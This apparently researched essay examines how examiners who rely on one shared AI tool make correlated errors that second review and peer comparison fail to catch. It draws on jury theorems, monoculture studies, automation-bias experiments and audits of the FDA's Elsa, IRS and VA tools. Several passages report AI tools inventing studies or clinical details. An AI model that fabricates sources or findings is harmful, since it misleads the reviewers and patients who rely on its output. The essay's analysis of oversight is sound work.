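# How examiners' shared reliance on one AI tool can let its errors escape oversight

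## Why a uniform error is harder to catch than scattered mistakes

Oversight bodies such as inspectorates, audit offices and benefit agencies rely on examiners, officials who inspect, audit or review cases and record their findings. Examiners increasingly start from a finding that an AI tool has drafted or a list of cases that it has ranked. A good tool can make each examiner more accurate, but it can also make the body worse at noticing the mistakes that remain, because examiners who rely on the same tool tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

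Imagine an office where ten examiners check medication records from care homes, a thousand files a year. In fifty of the files a nurse has struck out an entry and written a correction above it. The tool reads the struck-out entry as valid and drafts the finding "in order" when the record is nothing of the kind. Everywhere else it is very good. Working unaided, the ten examiners make sixty wrong findings a year between them, through haste or tiredness or one person's weak grasp of dosages, and the sixty fall all over the thousand files. Working from the tool's drafts they make forty-five, and forty of those are on files with struck-out entries. (In the other ten such files an examiner looked at the page and overruled the draft.)

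The tool has helped by the usual measure, since the error rate fell from 6% to 4.5%. But if a second reviewer checked every file, and the office settled every disagreement correctly, more errors would survive with the tool than without it. An unaided reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first examiner's would miss about four of the sixty errors made without the tool. A reviewer who worked from the same draft as the first examiner, and overruled it as rarely, would miss about thirty-two of the forty-five made with it.

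The examiners who sign the faulty drafts are deferring: they adopt the tool's answer in place of their own judgement, even when the tool is wrong. The same deference lowered the error rate on the other 950 files, so it isn't a fault in itself. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, is one of several reasons people defer. An examiner with forty files to clear by Friday may defer without any such bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias has led people in settings such as aviation to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and to act on incorrect advice. It adds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result, so a figure from one workplace is a poor guide to another.

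Correlated deference means that many examiners defer to the same tool. It tends to produce shared errors, which are mistakes from a common source that many examiners make on the same kind of case. In the imagined office, each file goes to one examiner, so no two examiners get the same file wrong. The forty errors are still shared, because any of the ten examiners would probably have made them.

Drift, a change in a tool's errors over time, can occur when the tool is updated or the cases change. If the supplier releases a version that misreads faxed pages, or if more care homes start striking out entries, the errors of all ten examiners change together, and a manager who compares the examiners with one another will not see anyone out of line.

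### What a second reviewer is for

When an examiner signs a finding, the truth is usually unavailable, so a second opinion serves as the check and disagreement signals a possible error. Breast screening is a well-documented example. At the sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a case closed when both readers said "no recall", while a disagreement went to one or more radiologists for arbitration. A cancer that both readers overlooked therefore never reached an arbitrator. Second readers could also choose to see the first reader's opinion, so the two readings were not fully independent even before AI was introduced.

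The mathematical case for asking several people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem applies to a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Independence is an easy premise to misjudge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that people who have no influence on one another can still err together, since anything that affects them all (shared evidence, a shared method, even a hot room) links their answers. Two examiners who have never met aren't independent if both read the same draft. Dietrich and List object to Condorcet's model on these grounds in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*.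 In their model, adding jurors can't make up for misleading evidence.

For files that the tool misreads, the problem is worse than a loss of independence. Condorcet's result reverses when each member is more likely to be wrong than right, so every added vote makes the majority less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are competent on average will often be incompetent in particular misleading circumstances, and a confidently worded but wrong draft creates such circumstances. In the imagined office, a single examiner gets one in five of the struck-out files right. Three examiners who each work from the draft and vote by majority would get about one in ten right. Sending every disagreement to arbitration does better than voting, but all three would still agree on the wrong answer in about half of these files.

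### A chain of four links

The claim that a shared tool lets errors escape oversight is a chain, and it needs all of these to hold:

1. The tool errs systematically, on a recognisable kind of case.
2. Examiners adopt the error.
3. Their errors therefore coincide.
4. The usual checks compare examiners with one another, and so stay quiet.

Any of the four can fail, so a body that suspects it has the problem must test each of them.

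Even if a tool makes only rare errors with no pattern, it still weakens second review, because two reviewers who open the same draft see the same error. But no particular kind of case will then go wrong year after year.

How often examiners adopt the AI's error varies widely between studies. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment with 27 radiologists in which wrong AI suggestions cut inexperienced readers' correct ratings of mammograms from 79.7% to 19.8%. A smaller effect appears in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where the second reader made the final decision and was right in 80.8% of cases when an AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. The AI was the less accurate first reader (74.0% against 84.5%), which is consistent with the first reading partly influencing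 the second reader.

The best experiment on whether sharing an AI tool makes people's errors coincide found the opposite, even though that effect seems almost logically necessary. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomised 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital into four groups, which had help from an AI tool during training, during the task, in both phases or in neither. The task was to judge 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. The researchers then formed committees of three from each group, took majority votes, and compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been had the members' errors been independent. They call the shortfall the dependence penalty. It was 0.051, about five percentage points of accuracy, without AI and 0.023 with AI help during the task alone.

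So a tool that everybody used made errors less shared. A plausible reason is that unaided trainees already erred together, on scans that fooled most of them, and the tool corrected many of those. They also didn't defer much when it mattered: on the five scans that the tool got wrong, the trainees who had help only during the task overruled it about two times in three. Five scans is a thin basis, and the researchers had told every aided trainee that the tool could be wrong. But the result is awkward for a common form of the argument. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, holds that human reviewers' errors are spread over people with different expertise and partly cancel, while AI errors are correlated. The unaided trainees are a reason to check how far the human errors were ever scattered. (The imagined office simply assumes it.)

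He and colleagues also found that trainees who had learned with the tool and then worked without it had the largest penalty, 0.064. Examiners may retain what they learned from a tool after they stop using it, so unaided staff may not provide an independent check.

Checks that look for disagreement between reviewers can miss an error they all make. Reviewers may agree because they are right or because they share a bias, and *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for data labelling, treats both as possible until further evidence distinguishes them. Most agreement statistics can't make this distinction because they use only the reviewers' answers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 between them cut visible splits from 95% of questions to 63% and raised unanimous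 error from about 5 in 100 million to about 1.5 in 100. A shared error can still come to light through evidence from outside the group of reviewers, for instance when a care home's patient falls ill and somebody reopens the file.

### Algorithmic monoculture

A similar worry arose earlier in the study of hiring and lending. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

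If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the second to hire gets the second name on a list whose mistakes have already shaped the first firm's choice. With its own independent ranking, it would get its top candidate unless the first firm had already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and is each firm's best choice whatever the other does, yet makes the two hires worth less in total than if both firms had kept their own evaluators, even without an outside shock.

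This can happen, but how much it matters is less clear. The conditions hold for some standard models of ranking error and fail for others, and in one of them sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In a worked example with three candidates, the loss was about 4%. When the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is better. A later analysis of a hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), bounds the loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that kind.

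Very little of the theorem applies to an inspectorate, because the loss in the model comes from competition for candidates, and examiners don't compete for candidates. A smaller observation in the same paper does apply. Suppose a committee with two posts to fill has hired the first name on its list, and can either take the second name or meet again the next day and rank everyone afresh. Under the first of the two conditions, the fresh ranking is better, even though it is no more accurate than the old one. A second reviewer is worth having for the same reason. Kleinberg and Raghavan also remark that the harm may be hard to notice, since it can persist at a low level without causing a dramatic failure.

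In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether systems that share components fail the same individuals. They divided the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated, so a value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. Using credit and census data, they trained sets of models either on the same examples or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing the examples generally raised the overlap, though not in every comparison.

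The two arrangements had nearly identical error rates, so nobody could have told them apart by accuracy alone. The manager in the imagined office, who is pleased to see a 4.5% error rate, has the same problem. The overlap in errors was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so breaking errors down by broad category may miss it.

Experiments on sharing a model, rather than data, gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues compared systems adapted from one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) with systems trained from scratch. On images, the errors of the systems trained from scratch overlapped most, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The language experiments, which compared ways of adapting one such model, came closer to the prediction. The idea that tools from the same vendor make the same errors is therefore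 a hypothesis to check for a given tool. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports a follow-up on commercial products, which found that the systems failed together or succeeded together more often than expected in every setting studied. These products came from different companies, so buying from a second supplier does not guarantee different mistakes.

Both original papers concern firms' decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Neither includes an examiner who reads the algorithm's output and may overrule it, or a reviewer who checks that examiner's finding. They are relevant to the first and third links but leave the other two open.

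### Tests of the whole chain

A limited search of recent preprints and the medical literature found no study that traces a tool's systematic error through an oversight body, from examiners' findings to the checks that should have caught it.

The closest evidence is a single-author preprint about forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three AI models from different companies 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones; Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. He then looked for the models' influence on human forecasts in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. Once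 he allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is weak evidence that people resist. By Spiro's own calculation, the test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. The forecasters were experts who, taken together, were far more accurate than any of the models and had little reason to defer. The "after" forecasts come from early 2023, before the models whose pull he measured were released, so nobody could have consulted those models. The comparison also relies on a launch date, with no record of which forecasters had used an AI model.

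## Recording which examiners depend on which tool

Spiro had to guess from a launch date who might have used an AI model, but an oversight body controls the system in which its examiners work. It can keep a dependence register by having that system save, with every finding, what AI output the examiner had seen. The register won't establish whether anybody deferred to the tool or whether the tool was wrong, but both questions are very hard to answer without it, and nobody can reliably fill it in years later.

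Many public bodies keep a list of their AI tools, but such a list doesn't record which examiners depend on which tool. US federal agencies, for example, maintain inventories of AI "use cases", meaning applications of AI to a particular need. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, listed 10 in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the audit office that works for Congress. GAO also found tools that the inventory had left out. Even a complete inventory wouldn't identify which of the IRS's findings from last year rest on a given tool.

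### Levels at which examiners can share a source

Two examiners can depend on the same thing without using the same product, so the register has to cover several levels.

The product is the easiest thing to record, since the body bought or built it. Each product runs on an underlying model. Two products with different names may share a model, and a product can change models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved its internal assistant, Elsa, from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini and kept the name, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). A register that listed only "Elsa" would mix the errors of two models, and those errors may or may not overlap.

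Another level is data, which includes a tool's training examples and the reference material it uses. Suppose the care-home office from the previous section buys a second tool, which ranks homes by risk, and both tools take their dosage limits from one medicines database. A wrong limit in the database would then cause errors in both tools.

Examiners may also share prompts (the instructions given to a chat tool) or templates for the finished document. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), two staff members built an application where colleagues can post prompts for either of the department's two main chat tools. When inspectors looked, it held 135 prompts, 79 of them clinical, and VA did not curate them, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). If a popular prompt asked only for a patient's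 current medicines, every note written with it could omit a drug the patient had stopped taking the week before, whichever tool the author used.

Unofficial use is the hardest level to record. An examiner who pastes case notes into a public chatbot on a phone leaves no trace in the case system, and if several colleagues do the same, they share a tool that the body has never tested. The body can ask about other tools when the examiner signs the finding, but an examiner who expects a reprimand will probably say there were none. An anonymous survey should give a more accurate estimate of how common the practice is, but it won't show which findings were affected. The estimate matters even where unofficial use is rare, because some findings marked "no tool" will have been made with one, and they will distort any comparison between aided and unaided work to that extent.

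### What to save with each finding

Here are four entries as the care-home office might keep them. Each also carries the examiner's name and the date.

| File | Tool and version | What the examiner saw | Examiner's own finding before seeing it | Signed finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 211 | Drafting tool 3.1 | Draft finding, "in order" | None recorded | In order |
| 212 | Drafting tool 3.2 | Draft finding, "in order" | Not in order | In order |
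| 213 | Drafting tool 3.2 | Summary of entries, no draft finding | None recorded | Not in order |
| 214 | None | The file only | Not applicable | In order |

Without a record of the tool and version used, the office can't trace a fault. Suppose the supplier admits that version 3.1, which the office ran from March to May, misread faxed pages. A record of versions would let the office reopen only the affected period's files, about 250, instead of all thousand from that year or, more likely, none. Without that record, the office also can't tell whether a rise in errors came from an update or from a change in the cases, because it doesn't know when the tool was updated. For a chat tool, "version" has to include the model, the prompt and the date of the reference data. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may change it without renaming it, so the time of use is worth recording too.

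Without a copy of the tool's output as the examiner saw it, the office can't tell whether a wrong finding came from a faulty draft that the examiner signed or a sound one that the examiner overruled. Keeping only the prompt isn't enough, because a chat tool may answer the same prompt differently next week. If nobody in the imagined office had kept the drafts, the manager would have the forty wrong findings and no sign of what they had in common. For a tool that ranks cases, the office needs to record the case's place on the list, along with the cases that the tool ranked too low for anyone to open.

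The timing matters because files 211 and 212 otherwise look the same, with an identical draft and signature. In file 212, the examiner had reached the opposite finding and changed it after reading the draft. In file 211, nobody can know whether the examiner agreed with the draft or deferred to it. Similarly, if an office doesn't record whether a second reviewer reached a finding before or after reading the draft, it can't tell whether that finding was independent.

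Software can fill in the tool, the version and the output with little effort, at least where the tool sits inside the case system. Asking examiners to record their own finding first uses up much of the time the draft was supposed to save. An office could ask for it on a random one in twenty files. In the imagined office, that would be fifty files a year, and two or three of them would contain struck-out entries. The sample would give a rough idea of how often examiners change their minds after seeing a draft, but very little information about any particular kind of file. Examiners who know the draft comes next may also just type a guess.

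### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA reviews medicines and medical devices and inspects the factories that make them. It has different centres for drugs, biological products and other areas, and AI came into the agency through separate trials. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy, told PharmaVoice in July 2026 that Elsa grew out of CDER GPT, a program developed by the drug centre. The FDA launched Elsa across the agency in June 2025, after a pilot with scientific reviewers. The agency was already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols and identify high-priority inspection targets. About 6,000 staff were soon using it each week, according to *FDA* (2025), a report from an industry meeting by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

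Choosing one tool simplifies record-keeping, since there is one product to test and one set of logs to keep. But it also removes a barrier to the spread of errors, because a fault in the drug centre's own program would mostly have stayed in the drug centre.

Several staff members soon complained to CNN that Elsa frequently invented studies or misrepresented research, and one called it unreliable for anything that staff lacked the time to double-check, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. The complaints include no error rate, so they show that the problem occurred but not how often. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, acknowledged that Elsa could "hallucinate" (make things up) like other tools of its kind.

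At the industry meeting in June 2025, Walsh gave two reasons for confidence. The first was that Elsa has to cite its sources when staff work on documents, and so can't invent things. He later told RAPS that this held only when staff used it with document libraries. A citation makes an invented study easy to catch, but a tool can cite a real study and still describe it wrongly. Walsh's second reason was that work at the agency passes through several layers of people, so nothing goes out without "a lot of eyes" on it. But if a reviewer, a team leader and a director all read Elsa's summary and none of them opens the studies, all three are relying on Elsa's reading. FDA staff may well open the studies, and the agency could find out from a register of what each person saw and when.

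In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and a data platform called HALO, which merged more than 40 data sources, systems and portals. Until then staff had uploaded documents to each chat. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said. A reviewer who gathers the documents might notice that one is missing, whereas reviewers who ask Elsa to find them all depend on the same search as well as its summaries. Athni warns that an error in either could now spread across the review pipeline, though he doesn't report a case where one has.

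Examiners who use the same tool don't always share every part of it. An FDA official said that HALO keeps data "compartmentalized and segmented by center" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*), and Fakhouri described reference databases tailored to each centre. A faulty database might therefore mislead examiners at one centre, while a weakness in the model could affect every centre. Elsa 4.0 also offers custom agents, and a badly designed one might mislead a single team. An entry that named only the product would not show which examiners rely on the same database, model or agent.

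The FDA's main reassurance is that people remain in charge. Officials said in May 2026 that AI was not making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule it out for the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). The FDA adds that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and how staff use its output. Even if both statements are true, staff can still defer to a tool that makes no decisions. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, explained that AI was helping to pick low-risk facilities for a pilot of one-day inspections, according to the same Hogan Lovells account. If the AI wrongly rates a factory as low-risk, the inspector who spends a day there still makes every decision in person, but has less time to find what is wrong.

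We also learn little from figures on how many people use AI, because they don't show what people use it for. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. They could have been using them to tidy an email or to summarise the evidence on a drug's side effects.

Makary and Walsh both left in May 2026 (Mintz, *FDA in Flux*, 2026), and in July Fakhouri thought the agency's divisions might drift back to separate approaches. The FDA has since created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI (BioSpace, *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA's stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*). National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews,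 inspections and investigations, and that two councils oversee and support the agency's use of the technology. None of these public statements describes a record of what Elsa showed to whom in each review, though the agency may keep one internally. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for the old term alone will miss recent documents.

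### Two audits of missing records

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, reported on five AI uses that help the IRS select its workload. The IRS classes all five as high-impact, a federal label that brings extra safeguards. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). IRS staff told the auditors that they had checked the data, and FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* also describes checks that the agency didn't consistently document. The testing may therefore have been adequate despite the missing records.

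All five uses draw on the same data warehouse, whose internal web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. One wrong field in the warehouse could distort all five selections, but five separate inventory entries would not show that they share a data source. The racial gap in US tax audits shows why case selection matters. The IRS agreed to finish the missing impact assessments by November 2026 and told the auditors that it had put standard data-quality procedures in place in July.

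Better documentation of each tool would still not show which cases it was used on. An earlier audit by the same inspector general, covered by Accounting Today, recommended that the IRS use the results of its examinations to monitor and refine its selection models and correct any drift. To do that, the IRS has to know which version of which model was used to select each return.

The VA inspector general's June 2026 review concerns clinicians rather than examiners, but it describes what happens when nobody marks the records made with AI. VA staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for clinical notes and summaries of care. VA cannot measure how widely they do so or identify afterwards which records they made this way.

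The inspectors searched VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is poor evidence that AI caused no errors, because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without knowing that a chat tool had drafted the note. In a study of AI-written clinical notes cited in the review, 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of those inventions might have affected diagnosis or treatment. The rate for VA's own tools and prompts could be quite different.

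VA accepted two of the three recommendations and the third in principle, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. It plans to add an AI category to its incident reports, which will help when someone already suspects the tool. To find other notes with the same mistake, VA would also need to mark the notes themselves. It is unclear whether its promised "transparency mechanisms" will include such a mark.

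The VA Office of Inspector General is itself an oversight body whose examiners used a shared tool. Its inspectors ran interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses through Copilot Chat, one of the two tools under review, using standardised prompts that their peers had reviewed. They disclosed this in an appendix, adding that they had checked the output against the source material and took full responsibility for the report. This is more open than the FDA's general assurances. But the appendix doesn't include the version, link any finding to a particular output, or record whether the inspectors had formed a view before they read the output. Checking output against its source also catches inventions more reliably than omissions. In the study that the inspectors cite, omissions were more common than inventions, and 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information never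 reached the note.

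## Measuring how often examiners adopt the tool's errors

A dependence register lets a manager count how often examiners sign the tool's drafts. A high count is weak evidence of deference, because examiners should accept most of a good tool's drafts. The tool in the imagined care-home office is wrong on fifty files in a thousand. If its other 950 drafts are right, a perfect examiner accepts 95% of the drafts. A careless examiner who overrules one draft in twenty at random also accepts 95%, but signs 47 or 48 of the fifty wrong drafts and overrules about as many right ones.

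The useful figure is the share of the tool's wrong answers that examiners also gave, minus the share of those cases on which they would have made the same mistake unaided. In the imagined office, examiners signed forty of the fifty wrong drafts, or 80%. Unaided, they made mistakes on 6% of all files, so they would have got about three of those fifty wrong. The drafts added about 37 errors, raising the error rate on those files by 74 percentage points.

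If *w* is the error rate with the wrong draft and *u* is the unaided error rate on the same cases, the tool adds *w* − *u* to the error rate. Dividing that by 1 − *u* gives the proportion of otherwise correct findings that the draft made wrong. Here it is 37 out of 47, or 79%, assuming that a wrong draft never corrects an examiner's error.

Leaving out the unaided rate can reverse the conclusion drawn from a result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press account of a July 2026 study, describes ten readers who judged 60 breast scans unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool wrongly flagged 14 of the scans. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these unaided and 39% with the tool. The 39% alone would suggest heavy deference, but these were hard scans, and readers did better on them with the tool's wrong advice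 than with none. On 14 cancers that the tool failed to flag, the median reader did worse with the tool, catching 39% compared with 71% unaided.

People and AI tools can also share weaknesses even if the people have never used the tools. Spiro compared the average bias of AI models with that of human forecasters in five subject areas, such as health and technology. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. He infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. The correlation rests on only five subject areas and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, a tool trained on an inspectorate's past findings could easily learn its examiners' habits, and the examiners' errors would then match the tool's even if none of them deferred to it.

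### Ways to test for deference

An office can ask examiners for a finding, show them the tool's answer and let them revise their finding. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and radiography students this way. Each participant judged three sets of X-rays before and after seeing an AI's output. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 sets in the pool. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students judged X-rays that showed an injury or disease.

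This before-and-after design shows which examiners changed their minds and in which direction. It probably understates how much examiners defer to the tool in ordinary work, because examiners who must commit to a finding first have already read the file. They might only skim it if they saw the tool's draft first. Some examiners will also change their answer simply because they looked twice. A comparison group that takes a second look without seeing the tool's answer would show how often this happens.

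Testers can plant wrong advice instead of waiting for the tool to make enough mistakes. Estimating an adoption rate to within ten percentage points either way takes roughly 60 to 100 wrong drafts, and if the tool errs on one file in twenty, testers would need 1,200 to 2,000 ordinary files to get that many. But the planted errors may not resemble real ones. If they are cruder than the tool's own mistakes, examiners will catch more of them, and if there are too many, examiners will grow suspicious. In live work, someone also has to remove the planted errors before a care home receives a false finding.

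The third option is to withhold the draft on a random share of files while the tool still produces and stores it. Once the office has established the right answers by other means, it can pick out the files with wrong drafts and compare examiners who saw the draft with those who didn't. This option is the closest to ordinary work, and it also measures the tool's benefits on files where the draft was right. The office must choose the files at random, because examiners who can ask for a draft will probably ask when a file is difficult.

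Withholding the tool measures how examiners perform without it now, which may differ from how they performed before it arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in patients could explain the fall. But if using the tool does weaken unaided skill, a comparison with today's unaided examiners will understate the harm.

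### Whether experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned earlier. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

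In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues used a commercial tool for detecting aneurysms, or bulges, in the brain's blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 scans both with and without the tool, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the tool had flagged something that wasn't an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | False alarms on brain scans rated "certainly not present", without AI | The same, with AI |
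| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The mammogram figures are larger but harder to interpret, because the study compared mammograms that came with correct advice against others that came with wrong advice and had no unaided reading. Suppose the least experienced group would have rated 60% correctly on their own (an invented figure). Correct advice would then have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by 40 points, so the 60-point drop would combine both effects. The aneurysm study includes an unaided reading, so its first row is better evidence of harm even though the numbers are smaller.

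Both studies suggest that experience helps protect examiners from the tool's errors, but their most experienced groups were very small. The mammogram study had five people in that group, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The aneurysm study had three. Those three specialists gave the same number of "certainly not present" ratings in both rounds, which shows that examiners can resist the tool, but not that senior staff generally do. The five in the mammogram study still went wrong more than half the time when the tool's advice was wrong.

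The aneurysm study also suggests that speed is a poor sign of deference. The three specialists read scans faster with the tool, taking 118 seconds per scan instead of 154, but showed no significant shift towards its false alarms. The least experienced readers found 69% of the real aneurysms without the tool and all of them with it. Removing the tool to stop these readers from accepting false alarms would also have meant missing more real aneurysms.

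### Missed problems and false alarms

An inspection tool can report a fault that isn't there or miss one that is, and examiners may respond differently to the two errors. The aneurysm study tested only the first kind. Many of its readers assumed the supplier had tuned the tool to catch everything, and worried little about what it might miss. The study of ten mammography readers suggests they should have worried more. Readers could look at a flagged spot and dismiss it, but nothing drew their attention to a cancer the tool had left unmarked. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on such cases than in the unaided round.

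Everyone in that study read the scans unaided first, so the results could also be explained by readers becoming more reluctant to recall patients by the second round. That would have led them to dismiss more false alarms and miss more cancers, as the researchers found. Reversing the order for half of the readers would have helped to rule this out.

The distinction matters for the care-home office because the tool's mistake is to mark a file "in order" when it isn't. A test that planted only false accusations could produce good results without measuring whether examiners catch this error.

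In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct. For half of the teachers the work deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and for the rest it deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

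When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the colleague figure. After adjusting for differences among teachers and districts, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

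For an oversight body, the size of the error under both labels matters more than the headline result, the effect of the AI label. Teachers only had to count ticks, but when they were given a mark that was three points off, their final marks were off by between 1.4 and 1.9 points on average, whoever they thought had supplied it. Some of that error may be ordinary carelessness, because the experiment had no group that marked the work without a suggested mark. But if much of it is deference to the suggested mark, most of that deference has little to do with AI.

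Sánchez describes a medical experiment that supports the same conclusion. The same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. AI still poses a special problem in an office where everyone uses one tool, because the tool's bad advice reaches every examiner who opens a file of the kind it misreads, while a colleague's reaches only the few people who ask that colleague.

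The teachers' survey answers also suggest that asking staff how much they trust the tool is a poor way to measure deference. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated the AI marker as less competent than the colleague, yet they let more of the AI's harsh mark stand. The researchers attribute much of this effect to harshness making the AI seem more competent, but the explanation is tentative because they measured perceptions of competence after the teachers had marked the work.

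People may also follow a tool they don't believe. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. An inspector who can accept the draft with one click, but has to justify every departure from it in writing, has a similar incentive, which training in how AI goes wrong would not remove.

### Ranked lists and AI labels in office work

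Fingerprint examiners already work in a way that many inspectorates are adopting. A computer searches a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene and returns a ranked list, and the examiner decides whether any of them matches. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* explains that the list often includes prints that look very similar but belong to somebody else.

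For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2012), Dror and Wertheim slipped altered candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. They used 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each and chose where the true match appeared, if there was one. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. Examiners also made more false matches near the top of a list, even when the true match was further down.

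Because the researchers had set the order, a candidate's position gave no evidence of whether it matched. The examiners may have trusted the computer's ranking or just looked hardest at whatever came first. An office that wants to change how people work would need to know which, but the distinction matters less for estimating shared errors, because either habit would lead different examiners to the same wrong candidate. The experiment is old and doesn't involve modern AI, but the examiners were doing their real jobs, which is an advantage over most of the medical studies.

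Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, studied something closer to a drafting tool. Four policy experts sorted paragraphs of interviews about Indian AI policy into 20 topics. Each expert labeled one transcript unaided and another with topics already suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. The experts chose 44% of the topics GPT-4 had assigned when they worked unaided and 71% when they could see its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

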